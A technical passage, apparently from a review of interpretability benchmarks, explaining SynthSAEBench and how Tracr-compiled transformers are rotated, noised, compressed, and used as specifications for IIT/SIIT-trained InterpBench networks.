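The case for a clean model is stronger when the test is simple in one respect and difficult in others. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is such a test for sparse autoencoders. A generator takes the place of the transformer and its program. It selects which of 16,384 known features are on, gives each a strength, and adds up their directions to produce a 768-dimensional activation vector. The sparse autoencoder receives only the vectors and has to recover the features.

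The vectors are less tidy than a compiled residual stream. With about 21 features per dimension, their directions have to overlap. A typical feature's direction has a cosine of about ±0.15 with the direction it overlaps most, so when that other feature is on with strength 1 and the first is off, reading the first gives about ±0.15 instead of 0. Some features tend to occur together. Many also form hierarchies, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be on only if "dog" is on, and related features such as "dog" and "bird" exclude each other.

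The test still favors sparse autoencoders in one respect, because every feature is a direction and the vectors are simple sums, as the autoencoders assume. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call it a "controlled lower-bound test" and argue that a design that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a real language model. They treated each unit of an autoencoder as a detector for the feature it matched best, and scored it with F1, which is 1 only if the unit is active exactly when the feature is on. The best of the five designs they tried averaged about 0.88. Simple probes that they trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the vectors contained nearly all the information needed to detect those features.

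Knowing the true features also let Chanin and Garriga-Alonso detect a failure in the matching pursuit autoencoder, which picks directions one at a time, subtracting each from the vector before choosing the next. It reconstructed the vectors better than any other design but was poor at identifying the features. When they increased the overlap between directions, it reconstructed the vectors better but matched the true features less well. They conclude that it was exploiting the overlap to fit the vectors without learning the features. On a language model, where the true features are unknown, researchers could have seen only the better reconstruction.

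Some evidence suggests that these results carry over to real language models. The design that identified features best on the synthetic data, despite mediocre reconstruction, also does well on SAEBench, a set of tests that use real models. Matching pursuit autoencoders show the opposite pattern on both.

The name "lower bound" is a little too strong, however. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that the directions overlap more than trillions of features would at the width of a modern language model. They also recommend autoencoders with only 4,096 units, far fewer than the number of features, which makes a unit more likely to mix several features. They defend this choice on the grounds that autoencoders for language models are probably too narrow as well. But they acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features, or how strongly real features overlap and correlate. If the synthetic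 data is harder than a language model in any of these respects, an autoencoder could fail the test and still work on a language model.

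## Making compiled models less tidy by compression, rotation and noise

After Tracr compiles a transformer, researchers can easily remove some of the tidiness that critics object to. They can rotate the residual stream so that variables no longer line up with its coordinates, or add noise so that weights or activations are no longer exact. They can also compress the stream into fewer dimensions, which forces variables to share dimensions and can produce superposition. But a compiled network is useful only as long as its program still describes it, and larger changes make that less certain.

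### Rotating the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the residual stream by an orthogonal matrix R, a square matrix for which RRᵀ is the identity matrix. Suppose the vector at some position is a row x, and a layer reads it through a weight matrix A and writes its result back through a matrix B. After the rotation, the stream holds xR instead of x. If we replace A with RᵀA, the layer reads xRRᵀA = xA, as before. If we replace B with BR, the layer's result enters the stream already rotated. We make the same changes where the network turns tokens into vectors and where it reads off the answer. Every layer then receives the same information as before, so the network gives the same output on every input.

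A 45-degree rotation turns an is_x of 1 and an answer of 1/2 into coordinates of 0.35 and 1.06. A layer can still recover is_x by adding the coordinates and dividing by √2, and the answer by subtracting the first from the second and dividing by √2. The rotation changes the weights for reading is_x from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71). In the full 14-dimensional stream, a random rotation spreads each variable over all the coordinates, with a typical weight of about 0.27.

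Rotation works so easily here because Tracr leaves out layer normalisation. Full layer normalisation first subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates, and that average depends on where the axes are. For example, the subtraction turns (2, 2) into (0, 0), but the same vector rotated by 45 degrees is (0, 2.83), which becomes (-1.41, 1.41). In a network with this step, researchers would have to rotate the subtraction too, or the outputs would change. A version that only divides the vector by its length would cause no trouble, since rotation doesn't change lengths.

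Rotation also preserves the angles between the variables' directions. The dot product of two rotated directions uR and vR is uRRᵀvᵀ = uvᵀ. In the example, the directions for is_x and the answer are now (0.71, 0.71) and (-0.71, 0.71). Their dot product is still 0, so a layer can read either variable exactly, without interference from the other.

So rotation defeats only methods that read single coordinates. A linear probe does as well as before, because any direction that worked in the original network has an equivalent in the rotated one. A sparse autoencoder's task is slightly harder, because it can no longer succeed by returning its input unchanged, but it still has to find only as many directions as there are dimensions, all at right angles to each other.

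Rotation doesn't change the inside of an MLP layer either. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the neurons can't be mixed without changing the result. For example, the ReLU turns inputs (1, -1) into (1, 0), but rotating the inputs by 45 degrees to (1.41, 0), applying the ReLU and rotating back gives (1, -1). Each neuron in a rotated compiled network therefore keeps its one narrow function, and each head keeps its sharp attention.

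Some evidence suggests that arbitrary rotations are realistic. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) studied networks ranging from a two-layer transformer to the small language model Pythia-70m. Independently trained transformers computed the same function, but their residual streams differed by an essentially random rotation. A single orthogonal matrix, fitted on one batch of activations, undid the difference between two networks, so features that a sparse autoencoder had learned on one could be used on the other without retraining. This supports rotating compiled networks, but it also shows how easily a rotation can be undone.

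A random rotation may leave a compiled model slightly less aligned with its coordinates than a trained one. Anthropic's *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* examines evidence that some individual coordinates of a trained residual stream have special meaning, although in theory none should. The paper tentatively attributes this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that scales its steps separately for each coordinate, and rules out layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes. The alignment is presumably partial. If trained networks put every feature exactly on an axis, two of them would differ mostly by a reordering of coordinates, and McCann would not have found random rotations.

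### Why a little noise can break a compiled head

Adding small random numbers to compiled weights makes them more like trained weights, which are rarely exactly 0 or 1. But even a tiny error can ruin the result of a compiled attention head, because Tracr multiplies the raw attention scores by 100. Suppose a head should average over two positions that both have a raw score of 1, but an error raises one score to 1.01. After the multiplication, the scores are 100 and 101. The softmax depends only on their difference, so the positions get 1/(1 + e) and e/(1 + e) of the attention, or about 0.27 and 0.73, instead of 0.5 each.

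At the second position of "x a c x", frac_prevs should output 1/2. A 1 per cent error in one score changes this to 0.27 or 0.73, depending on which score is wrong, so the output is off by 46 per cent. These figures ignore the marker that opens the sequence.

Counting is just as fragile. Tracr counts the positions that a program selects by having a head spread its attention evenly over them and the opening marker. If there are w selected positions, the marker gets 1/(1 + w) of the attention, and the next MLP layer works out w from that. For three positions, the marker should get 1/4. If its raw score is 1.01 instead of 1, it gets 0.48, which is closest to 1/2, the value for a count of 1. With an error ten times smaller, the marker gets 0.27, which is still closest to 1/4, so an MLP layer that sorts its input into buckets around the possible values returns the correct count of 3.

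The size of the factor determines how much damage an error does. The table shows the effect of three factors on a head that should divide its attention equally between two positions but has one raw score that is 0.01 too high.

| Factor | Attention to an unselected position, relative to a selected one | Attention to the two selected positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.4975 and 0.5025 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.475 and 0.525 |
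| 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.27 and 0.73 |

The same relationship holds in a trained model. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) varies GPT-2's softmax temperature, the inverse of such a factor, and measures how strongly attention responds to small changes in the scores. Below a temperature of 0.1, the maximum response across the model's 144 heads grows in proportion to the factor. At temperatures of 1 and above, it is about a hundred times smaller. Tracr's default corresponds to a temperature of 0.01.

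When a compiled network fails under slight noise, the failure comes mostly from Tracr's choice of factor, so it is little evidence of how trained networks handle noise. Researchers could lower the factor before adding noise. With a factor of 10, unselected positions still get almost no attention in short sequences, and the same error shifts an even split of attention by only 0.025.

### The few experiments that used noise

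Published experiments with noise in compiled transformers are scarce, and the two clearest examples had purposes other than realism. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) studies what further training does to abilities a network already has. It starts with compiled networks that count a letter or find, say, the fifth-largest letter in a sequence, then trains them to do the same for a different letter or rank. Because so many compiled weights are zero, this training tended to be unstable, with spikes in the gradients. To counter this, the researchers added Gaussian noise, written as N(0, 0.001), to the weights before training and used a simpler training algorithm than Adam.

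The noise was too small to affect performance. This fits the arithmetic above if 0.001 is the standard deviation, because even an error multiplied by the full factor of 100 would then typically shift a score by only 0.1. The experiment shows that researchers can make compiled weights slightly denser without breaking the network. It doesn't show how well an interpretability method would work on the noisy weights, or how much noise the network could tolerate.

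In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) did test a method for finding circuits, but they added noise to activations, not weights. Their method needs positive examples, on which a network uses the circuit, and negative examples, on which it doesn't. They train a sparse autoencoder on the attention heads' outputs for about ten examples, then record which feature is most active for each head on each example. If many of the features recorded for a head appear only on positive examples, the method assigns that head to the circuit.

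O'Neill and Bui could write negative examples for a language model by altering the text. In "When Elon and Sam finished their meeting, Elon gave the model to", for example, they replaced the second "Elon" with a third name so that no answer was clearly right. A compiled network has no such inputs because it runs its one program on every input.

They therefore created negative examples by changing the activations directly. A head computes a query, a key and a value vector at each position. The query and key determine where the head attends, and the value carries the information it moves. If the weight matrix for one of these vectors contained only zeros, they added Gaussian noise to the vector; otherwise, they set the vector to zero. They tried this on four compiled programs, which reverse a list, compute frac_prevs, sort a list and sort a list by frequency. The area under the ROC curve was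 1.0 on all four.

O'Neill and Bui acknowledge that good results were expected on such a simple task. The way they built the negative examples also reveals the answer. A component with nonzero weights varies on the positive examples and is zero on the negative ones, while a component with zero weights does the opposite. Picking every component that is zero on all the negative examples would probably have scored 1.0 too, without an autoencoder.

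The result does support a more modest claim, that the autoencoder uses many different features for active components and few for inactive ones. O'Neill and Bui take this as evidence for how their method works, but it can't show how accurate the method is on a trained network. On the three tasks in trained language models, the area was between 0.83 and 0.92 with one fixed group of settings, measured against circuits worked out by hand.

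### Noise and interference

Noise and superposition both make readings inexact, but only superposition makes the reading of one feature depend on the others. When the three features A, B and C share two dimensions at 120 degrees to each other, and A and B are both on with value 1, A and B each read as 0.5. Ablating A raises the reading of B to 1, so an experiment meant to reveal what A does also changes B. If A and B instead have their own dimensions, with a random error of about 0.1 added to each, ablating A leaves the reading of B at about 1, with the same kind of error as before.

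Errors drawn independently for each run also average out. Averaging over 100 runs reduces an error's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.01. Interference doesn't average out in this way, because it depends on which features are active. Whenever A is on, it contributes -0.5 to the reading of B, so averaging over inputs where A is on still leaves a contribution of -0.5.

Noise in the weights is more like interference, since it stays the same from one input to the next. If the weights that read is_x contain 0.01 instead of 0 for the answer, every reading of is_x includes 1 per cent of the answer, so the error depends on the input. However, the network still has a separate dimension for every variable despite small errors in the weights, so some set of weights can still read each variable exactly. No such weights exist for three features in two dimensions, because the features can cancel out.

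The pattern of interference in a trained network also reflects its data, since features tend to share dimensions when they are rarely active at the same time, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. This kind of interference also affects the weights of trained language models. Random errors are unrelated to the data, so to reproduce it researchers have to make the residual stream too small for its variables.

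### Compressing the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues compress the residual stream of a Tracr model from D dimensions to d by training a single D × d matrix, W. When a layer writes to the stream, the network multiplies the layer's output by W to reduce it to d dimensions. When a layer reads from the stream, the network multiplies the stream by Wᵀ to expand it back to D dimensions. All other weights stay frozen, so the layers are still the ones Tracr built, but they receive a slightly distorted version of their usual input.

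A layer that used to read x now reads xWWᵀ. If d equals D and W is orthogonal, WWᵀ = I and the compression is a rotation. If d is smaller than D, WWᵀ can't equal I, so the network has to lose some variables or mix them, and training determines which.

The training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over inputs. The output loss measures how far the compressed network's answer is from the original's, using mean squared error for numerical answers and cross-entropy for categorical ones. The layer loss pushes the compressed network to reach its answer by the same steps as the original. It is the sum over all layers of (hᵢ(x) - ĥᵢ(x))², where hᵢ(x) and ĥᵢ(x) are the outputs of layer i in the original and compressed networks for input x. Lindner and colleagues weighted the two losses equally and found that other weightings gave similar results. Training ran for 300,000 steps, which took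 one to four hours on two processor cores.

In the master's thesis *Inverse Tracr*, Baker (2023) rebuilt the procedure because the original code was not public. Baker showed that W can be merged into the layers' weights. Multiplying each layer's reading weights by Wᵀ and its writing weights by W in advance gives an ordinary transformer with a narrower residual stream and the same outputs.

Baker's experiments also show why both losses are needed. With the layer loss alone and a stream half the original size, compressed versions of random programs agreed with the originals on about 70 per cent of outputs on average, and some never agreed. No later layer reads the final answer, so W can discard it without affecting any layer's output. When Baker added the output loss, W kept the dimensions that hold the answer, and agreement rose to about 98 per cent.

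Training W can also introduce noise. In one test with the sorting program, Baker used no compression and started W at I plus some noise, so training only had to remove the noise, but it removed only part of it. Baker suspects this is because most of the inputs' entries are zero, so each input trains only a small part of W. When Baker trained on random vectors instead, W converged to I, but agreement with the original networks fell across the test programs.

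For a later dataset of 150,000 compressed networks, used to train decompilers, Baker rejected networks that agreed with the original on less than 90 per cent of outputs or had a layer loss above 0.05. Baker acknowledges that the 90 per cent limit was arbitrary. A network near that limit differs from its program on nearly one output in ten, so the program describes only approximately what the network computes.

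### What frac_prevs keeps

Lindner and colleagues compressed frac_prevs from 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss of performance. Compressing it further made performance worse. To see what the compression had done, they calculated how much the directions of the 14 original variables overlap in a version with 8 dimensions.

Each row of W is one variable's direction in the compressed stream, so the overlaps between variables are the dot products of the rows, which form the 14 × 14 matrix WWᵀ. Lindner and colleagues write this matrix as WᵀW, but with the shape they give for W, that product would be 8 × 8, with one row and one column for each compressed dimension. Elhage and colleagues also write WᵀW, but their W has the opposite shape. For three features at 120 degrees to each other, the overlap matrix has 1 along the diagonal and -0.5 everywhere else.

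In the compressed frac_prevs, the token "x", is_x and the answer mostly kept separate directions. The network dropped the dimensions for "a", "b" and "c", because the program only needs to know whether a token is "x". That leaves up to 11 variables for 8 dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles. Much of the overlap involved the position dimensions. Only one of these is on at a time, so they rarely interfere with each other, much like rare features in the toy networks. The factor of 100 limits how much overlap is possible, since even a 1 per cent difference between the scores of two selected positions would distort the average.

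For comparison, Lindner and colleagues also compressed the network with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data varies most. PCA did not single out the variables the program needs. For example, if four letters are equally common, the dimension for "a" is 1 a quarter of the time, so its variance is 0.19. The answer at the fourth position is an average over four such tokens, so its variance is only about 0.05. PCA is therefore more likely to keep the useless "a" dimension than the answer. The trained compression, unlike PCA, depends on what the later layers use.

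In the compressed network, the directions for is_x and the token dimension for "x" partly overlapped, which Lindner and colleagues attribute to the information they share. A sparse autoencoder that merges the two on the original network gets a lower score, but gradient descent also moved them closer together when space was limited. This suggests that merging them is less of a mistake than it appears when judged against the program.

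Compressed networks could still be a useful test for autoencoders. Each row of W gives the direction of one variable, so researchers can compare the rows with the directions an autoencoder finds. Lindner and colleagues propose related research that would try to reverse the compression with dictionary learning, which includes sparse autoencoders. Compressed Tracr networks use their variables in a computation with several steps, whereas the toy networks only have to reproduce their inputs. Networks that are trained to follow a small program may not be suitable for this test. Gupta and colleagues left feature-finding methods out of their evaluation because their semi-synthetic networks perform one task each and have too few features to show superposition.

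### The sorting program that changed its code

The rows of W are a reliable answer key only if the compressed network still computes the original variables. Lindner and colleagues found a case where it didn't, in sort_unique, a program that sorts a list without duplicates. The program compares each token with the others to work out its target position, then moves the token there. The compiled network represents the target position as a one-hot vector with one dimension for each possible position.

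The compressed version sorted almost perfectly. But when Lindner and colleagues compared its layer outputs with those of the original, the average cosine similarity stayed at about 0.8, where identical outputs would give 1. They traced the difference to the target position, which the compressed network seemed to store as a number in a single dimension instead of in one-hot form.

A head can match positions by number. Suppose a token's target is position t, and the head gives each position j the score tj - j²/2. For t = 2, positions 0 to 3 get scores of 0, 1.5, 2 and 1.5, so position 2 scores highest. Multiplying the scores by 100 raises its lead over positions 1 and 3 from 0.5 to 50, and practically all the attention goes to it. This is one way to match positions by number, and the compressed network may do it differently.

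The switch happened even though the layer loss penalises such changes and the layers' own weights were frozen. Lindner and colleagues call this a setback for building compression into the compiler, because the compiler's labels no longer describe the network exactly. They also see an opportunity, because such discrepancies could show how networks naturally represent a variable.

The network still seems to follow the broad steps of the program, working out a target position and then moving the token. Researchers could therefore probably still use the original key to test a method that only looks for the responsible heads and MLP layers, but not one that looks for representations. If a researcher trained a separate linear probe for each target position, as the one-hot key suggests, the probe for position 2 would fail, because a linear probe on a single number can separate high values from low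 ones but can't pick out 2 from 0, 1 and 3. The researcher might then wrongly conclude that the network doesn't store the target position.

The compressed model's accuracy stayed high despite the switch, and Lindner and colleagues noticed it only because they could compare the model with the original network layer by layer. This comparison doesn't show exactly what changed, because low similarity can mean either a new code for the same variable or a different algorithm. They had to look more closely at the layer outputs to see which variable was responsible.

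### Zeros that survive compression

Gupta and colleagues object that compression also leaves idle components idle. An idle layer outputs a vector of zeros, and zeros multiplied by W are still zeros. The same is true of rotation. Both change how the residual stream stores information, but not which components are active. The crude method of listing every component with a nonzero output therefore still finds the frac_prevs circuit.

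Much else inside the layers also stays the same, because their weights are frozen. Heads still multiply their scores by 100, and the neurons in MLP layers are still entries in a lookup table. W is also the same at every layer, so each variable keeps one direction throughout the network. Lindner and colleagues say that researchers could use a different matrix for each layer or train other weights. This might make the networks more realistic, but it would also allow them to depart further from the program.

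Noise is the only one of the three changes that can make an idle component active, but it wouldn't make the circuit much harder to find. If all the weights of an idle MLP layer are random numbers of about 0.001, its output is a sum over the neurons of products of two such weights, and stays far below 0.001. The components of the circuit in frac_prevs produce values of up to 1, so any reasonable threshold separates the two groups. Larger noise would make them harder to separate, but it would also disturb the circuit's components.

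Compiled networks also differ from language models in that their unneeded components are idle, while a component that a language model doesn't need for one task is usually used for another. To make the idle components compute something without affecting the answer, researchers have to train the layers instead of keeping the compiled weights. Gupta and colleagues, and later Tan and colleagues, did this with their semi-synthetic networks.

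## Training a new network to follow a compiled circuit

Gupta and colleagues train a new network, starting from random weights, to follow the same circuit as a compiled model. They use the compiled model only as a specification and don't modify its weights. Gradient descent sets every weight in the new network, as in ordinary training, so nobody has to decide how untidy the weights should be.

The hard part is controlling which algorithm the network learns. Training has to constrain the network's internal computation as well as match the compiled model's outputs, because networks can produce the same outputs in different ways, as the two compiled detectors of an "a" followed by a "b" do.

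### Making the same swap in two networks

Interchange intervention training (IIT) trains a network to follow a given circuit by swapping values inside the network as it learns. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced it to build knowledge about a task into a network, not to test interpretability methods. In one experiment, the input was a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determined which of the other three the network should name. The test grids had digits in positions where they had never appeared during training. A network with ordinary training got none of these right, while one trained with IIT got 94 per cent right, but only if values were also swapped between different parts of the grid.

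Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* illustrates the idea with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose we want the network to store the sum of the first two numbers in a particular neuron before adding the third. For the input 1, 3, 5, a program that works this way computes 1 + 3 = 4 and then 4 + 5 = 9. For 4, 5, 6, its first sum is 4 + 5 = 9. If we run the program on 1, 3, 5 but replace its first sum with the one from 4, 5, 6, it returns 9 + 5 = 14. We then run the network on 1, 3, 5, replace the neuron's value with its value on 4, 5, 6, and train the network to output 14. The network has to store the sum of the first two numbers in that neuron to give the right output for all such swaps.

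Gupta and colleagues use a compiled transformer as the program. They first fix a map Π from each head and MLP layer of the circuit to a counterpart in the same layer of the new network. For frac_prevs, suppose the new network has two layers with four heads each. Π could map the MLP layer that writes is_x to the first MLP layer, and the head that averages is_x to the third head in the second layer. The other seven heads and the second MLP layer would then have no counterpart in the circuit.

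Each training step uses a pair of inputs, a base and a source. Suppose the base is "x a c x" and the source is "a x c c", as in the earlier example of resample ablation. When we replace the base's is_x values with the source's, the compiled model outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. We make the same swap in the first MLP layer of the new network. Suppose the new network still outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. It evidently doesn't rely on that layer to find the "x" tokens, although its answers without the swap are all correct. Its output is off by 1 at the first position and by 1/4 at the last, so the mean squared error is (1 + 1/16)/4, or about 0.27. Gradient descent changes the new network's weights to reduce this error, while the compiled model stays fixed.

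The IIT loss adds up these errors over pairs of inputs:

L_IIT = Σ Loss(IntInv(Mᴴ, b, s, Vᴴ), IntInv(Mᴸ, b, s, Π(Vᴴ)))

Here Mᴴ is the compiled ("high-level") model and Mᴸ is the new ("low-level") one. Vᴴ is a component of the compiled model, and Π(Vᴴ) is its counterpart in the new model. IntInv(M, b, s, V) is the output of model M on base b with V set to its value on source s. The loss function is mean squared error for numerical outputs and cross-entropy for categorical ones.

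A small example from Geiger and colleagues shows how training a network to follow a circuit differs from ordinary training. Their network computes whether two inputs, p and q, are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two neurons, each of which should carry one input. The first computes 0.45p + 0.05q and the second 0.05p + 0.5q, and the network outputs "true" if their sum is greater than 1. The output is correct for all four combinations of inputs. When both are true, the sum is 1.05.

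If the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, false), swapping the first neuron should make the network act as if both inputs were true. But the sum is only 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it answers "false". When both inputs really are true, the sum passes the threshold only because each neuron also picks up a little of the other's input. There are 32 possible swaps, 16 ordered pairs of inputs for each of two neurons, and the network gets six wrong. It therefore agrees with the program after 81.25 per cent of swaps, which is its interchange intervention accuracy. A single IIT update raised this to 100 per cent.

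### Components that IIT never checks

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the IIT loss is zero, corresponding swaps in the program and the network always have the same effect. But the proof covers only components with a counterpart in the program. In a retrospective, Gupta recalls suspecting early on that networks trained this way would be "leaky", with components outside the circuit contributing to the answer.

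Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that should compute 3x + 2 and has three components, only one of which belongs to the circuit. In a made-up example of one way this can go wrong, component A, the one in the circuit, outputs 3x + 2, component B outputs x, component C outputs -x, and the network adds all three. The table shows the results of different swaps for x = 1.

| Swap | A | B | C | Output | Correct output |
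|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | -1 | 5 | 5 |
| A takes its value for x = 4 | 14 | 1 | -1 | 14 | 14 |
| B takes its value for x = 4 | 5 | 4 | -1 | 8 | 5 |

IIT swaps only A, and the network gives the correct output for every pair of inputs, so the IIT loss is zero. B and C still affect the output, but their effects cancel unless an intervention changes one of them. This would make the network a poor test case. Ablating B would change the output, so a circuit-finding method would report B as part of the circuit. That would be scored as a mistake, because B isn't in the compiled circuit.

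The problem also occurs in practice. When Gupta and colleagues trained networks with IIT alone, components outside the circuit often changed the answer.

### The strictness loss and the full algorithm

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a loss for the missing swaps:

L_strict = Σ Loss(y_b, IntInv(Mᴸ, b, s, Vᴸ))

Vᴸ is now a component with no counterpart in the compiled model, and y_b is the correct output for the base. Swapping it should not change the output, so any change counts as an error. In the last row of the table, the squared error is (8 - 5)² = 9, and gradient descent will reduce B's influence.

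The strictness loss allows unused components to output a nonzero constant. Suppose the network adds the outputs of A, which is 3x, and an unused component B, which is always 2. Swapping B's output between inputs replaces 2 with 2, so the strictness loss is zero, but setting it to zero changes the answer from 3x + 2 to 3x. This could explain some of the effects of zero-ablating components outside the circuit in these networks. The loss also makes a component's output constant only on the kind of inputs used in training, so the output may vary on others.

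A third loss, the behaviour loss, compares the network's output with the correct one when there is no swap at all:

L_behaviour = Σ Loss(y_b, Mᴸ(b))

It keeps the network from fitting the swapped runs at the expense of normal ones. For frac_prevs, with the same base and source as before, the three losses compare the network's output with these targets:

| Loss | What takes its value from the source | Target output |
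|---|---|---|
| IIT | A component in the circuit, here the is_x layer | 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 |
| Strictness | A component outside the circuit | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| Behaviour | Nothing | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

The original algorithm updates the weights three times for each batch of input pairs. First, it picks a random component of the compiled model, makes the swap in both networks and updates the new network's weights to reduce the IIT loss. Then it picks a random component outside the circuit, swaps it and updates the weights to reduce the strictness loss. Finally, it runs the base inputs without a swap and updates the weights to reduce the behaviour loss. Each update has the form θ ← θ - ℓ∇(wL), where θ is the network's weights, ℓ is the step size and w is the importance given to the loss L. Training continues until the network is accurate enough or the budget runs out.

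The losses can conflict. Gupta and colleagues varied the weight of the strictness loss on four tasks, keeping the weights of the other two losses at 1. A value of 0.5 worked best on average. At lower values, components outside the circuit affected the output more often, and at higher values the network followed the circuit less accurately. The best value depends on the task, though. The main models used values from 0.4 to 10, with 10 used for frac_prevs.

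Gupta reports trying to keep unused components out of the computation more directly, by stopping gradients from flowing outside the circuit and by freezing the weights there. Neither worked as well as the strictness loss. Gupta suspects this was because the networks were small and started from random weights. Frozen random components would keep adding noise to the few dimensions that the circuit needs, whereas the strictness loss made some of the unused components' outputs much smaller.

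### How InterpBench was built

Gupta and colleagues first released InterpBench with 17 semi-synthetic transformers. Sixteen of them follow circuits compiled from RASP programs that GPT-4 wrote. The tasks include frac_prevs, removing repeated tokens, and labelling tokens as rare, common or frequent.

Each layer of the new networks has up to four attention heads, and Gupta and colleagues randomly chose which heads to use for the circuit. They also halved the number of dimensions in each head and set the width of the residual stream to the number of heads times that smaller size. The compiled model's layout, which gives each variable its own subspace, therefore has no direct equivalent in the new network.

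Each task had between 20,000 and 120,000 random inputs, and the compiled model supplied the correct outputs. Gupta and colleagues trained each of the 16 networks until it scored 100 per cent on two measures, using separate validation inputs. The measures were interchange intervention accuracy and its strict version, which is the share of swaps outside the circuit that leave the output unchanged. Training usually took 1 to 8 hours on a single graphics processor.

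The map determines where the new network computes each variable, but not how. The network can store is_x along any direction, or in some less simple form, and its attention can be as soft as the task permits. The map also treats each head as a single unit, so a head can contribute through the positions it attends to, the information it moves, or both. So Gupta and colleagues don't distinguish between a head's query, key and value inputs when they score methods on these networks.

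The circuit needn't come from RASP. The seventeenth network performs indirect object identification (IOI) with a simplified version of the circuit that researchers identified by hand in GPT-2 Small. In "When Ann and Bob met, Ann gave a book to", one head finds where the repeated name first appeared, a second copies the name from that position, and a third raises the score of every name except that one, which leaves "Bob". The network has six layers of four heads, and each step of the circuit corresponds to a whole layer instead of a single head, so the answer key is coarser than for the other 16 networks. But the third head raises the scores of some possible next tokens, which RASP programs can't do.

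Gupta and colleagues later added 69 networks, which brought the total to 86. Ten of the new networks follow further programs by Gupta and colleagues, and the other 59 follow programs from Thurnherr and Scheurer's collection. All 69 score at least 99.6 per cent on both measures, but not all reach 100 per cent.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses the map to trace each trained component back to the RASP variable it should compute. This gives an answer key for methods that explain in words what a component does, rather than methods that find circuits. The key covers 163 components in 84 circuits, or about two per circuit, so most of these circuits are small.

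*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* uses SIIT to train many different networks to implement the same algorithm. The networks have 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 heads, and residual streams of 32 to 2,048 dimensions. A compiler gives a program only one standard form, so training lets researchers test whether a method can identify the same algorithm in networks that otherwise have little in common.

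The training doesn't always produce a usable network. Tan and colleagues applied it to 30 further programs from Thurnherr and Scheurer's collection and kept only the 8 networks that passed their reconstruction check. If harder programs fail more often, the networks that were kept will be biased towards circuits that are easy to train.

### A revised training procedure

In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) changed the way the three losses work together. They found it troubling that the original algorithm updates the weights for each loss separately, since each update moves towards the minimum of a different function. The obvious alternative is to add the losses and make one update:

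L = w₁L_behaviour + w₂L_IIT + w₃L_strict

Gupta and colleagues had found that training on the summed loss worked worse, and Anders got the same result with the usual settings of Adam, which scales its steps using a running average of past squared gradients. A setting called β₂ controls how many updates this average covers, roughly the last 1,000 at the usual value of 0.999 and the last 10 at 0.9. When Anders lowered β₂ to 0.9, training on the summed loss succeeded.

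Anders and Garriga-Alonso gave the IIT loss a weight of 1 and the behaviour and strictness losses 0.4 each. They reasoned that the latter two both reward the correct answer to the base input, while matching the compiled model under swaps is the hardest part of the training. However, *Add new models*, a Hugging Face upload record for some of the later InterpBench networks, lists a strictness weight of 0.7 for one of them.

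Another change is meant to prevent backup behaviour. The original algorithm swaps only one unused component at a time. Suppose two unused heads both copy the output of a head in the circuit, and a later MLP layer discards whichever of the three outputs differs from the other two. Swapping either unused head alone would have no effect, so the strictness loss would be zero even though the network uses both. The IIT loss discourages this to some extent, because the output has to change when the circuit's own head takes a value from another input. But Anders and Garriga-Alonso worried that a network could still use such copies to reduce its overall loss.

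Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore include each unused component in the swap with a probability of 50 per cent, independently of the others. Any two unused heads are now swapped together in a quarter of the runs, so neither can reliably compensate for the other. In the frac_prevs example, which has eight unused components, an average of four are swapped at once. Anders and Garriga-Alonso only speculate about backup behaviour and don't show that the original networks had it. Gupta and colleagues still adopted the summed loss, the lower β₂ and the new sampling for their 69 later networks.

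Anders and Garriga-Alonso also made the accuracy check more thorough. The earlier check tested swaps of only one circuit component on each batch of validation inputs. The new check tests every component in turn and averages the results.

Even so, training can sample only a small share of the possible swaps. Eight unused components have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, so if a circuit left out nearly all of them, there would be around 10⁴⁶ combinations. Gupta says the method doesn't scale, partly because of this growth and partly because SIIT took a long time to get working even on Tracr's small programs, and now considers the project elegant but useless for large models. Random sampling worked on the small networks without trying every combination, but nobody has shown that it would be enough for a network the size of a language model.

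### Several circuits through one MLP layer

Each InterpBench network performs a single task, so training puts little pressure on its neurons to become polysemantic. Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to produce polysemantic neurons by training one network to implement several known circuits in the same MLP layers. A neuron might then respond both to an unbalanced parenthesis and to a repeated letter. They wanted this to arise from gradient descent, so they did not force it by assigning different variables to the same neurons.

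The hand-designed circuits perform four tasks. Two check whether a string of parentheses is balanced and whether it has more opening than closing parentheses. Of the other two, one removes letters that repeat the previous letter, and the other removes letters that have appeared anywhere earlier.

The choice of training inputs also matters, as the first task shows. The circuit counts +1 for each opening parenthesis and -1 for each closing one. It separately checks that the running total never falls below zero and that it ends at zero. The string "(()" passes the first check and fails the second, while "())(" does the opposite. Random strings nearly always fail, so a network could be right about 99 per cent of the time by always answering "unbalanced". Many would also fail both checks. Swapping in a pass on one check wouldn't change the answer for those strings, so the network would learn nothing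 from the swap. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore included many strings that fail exactly one check.

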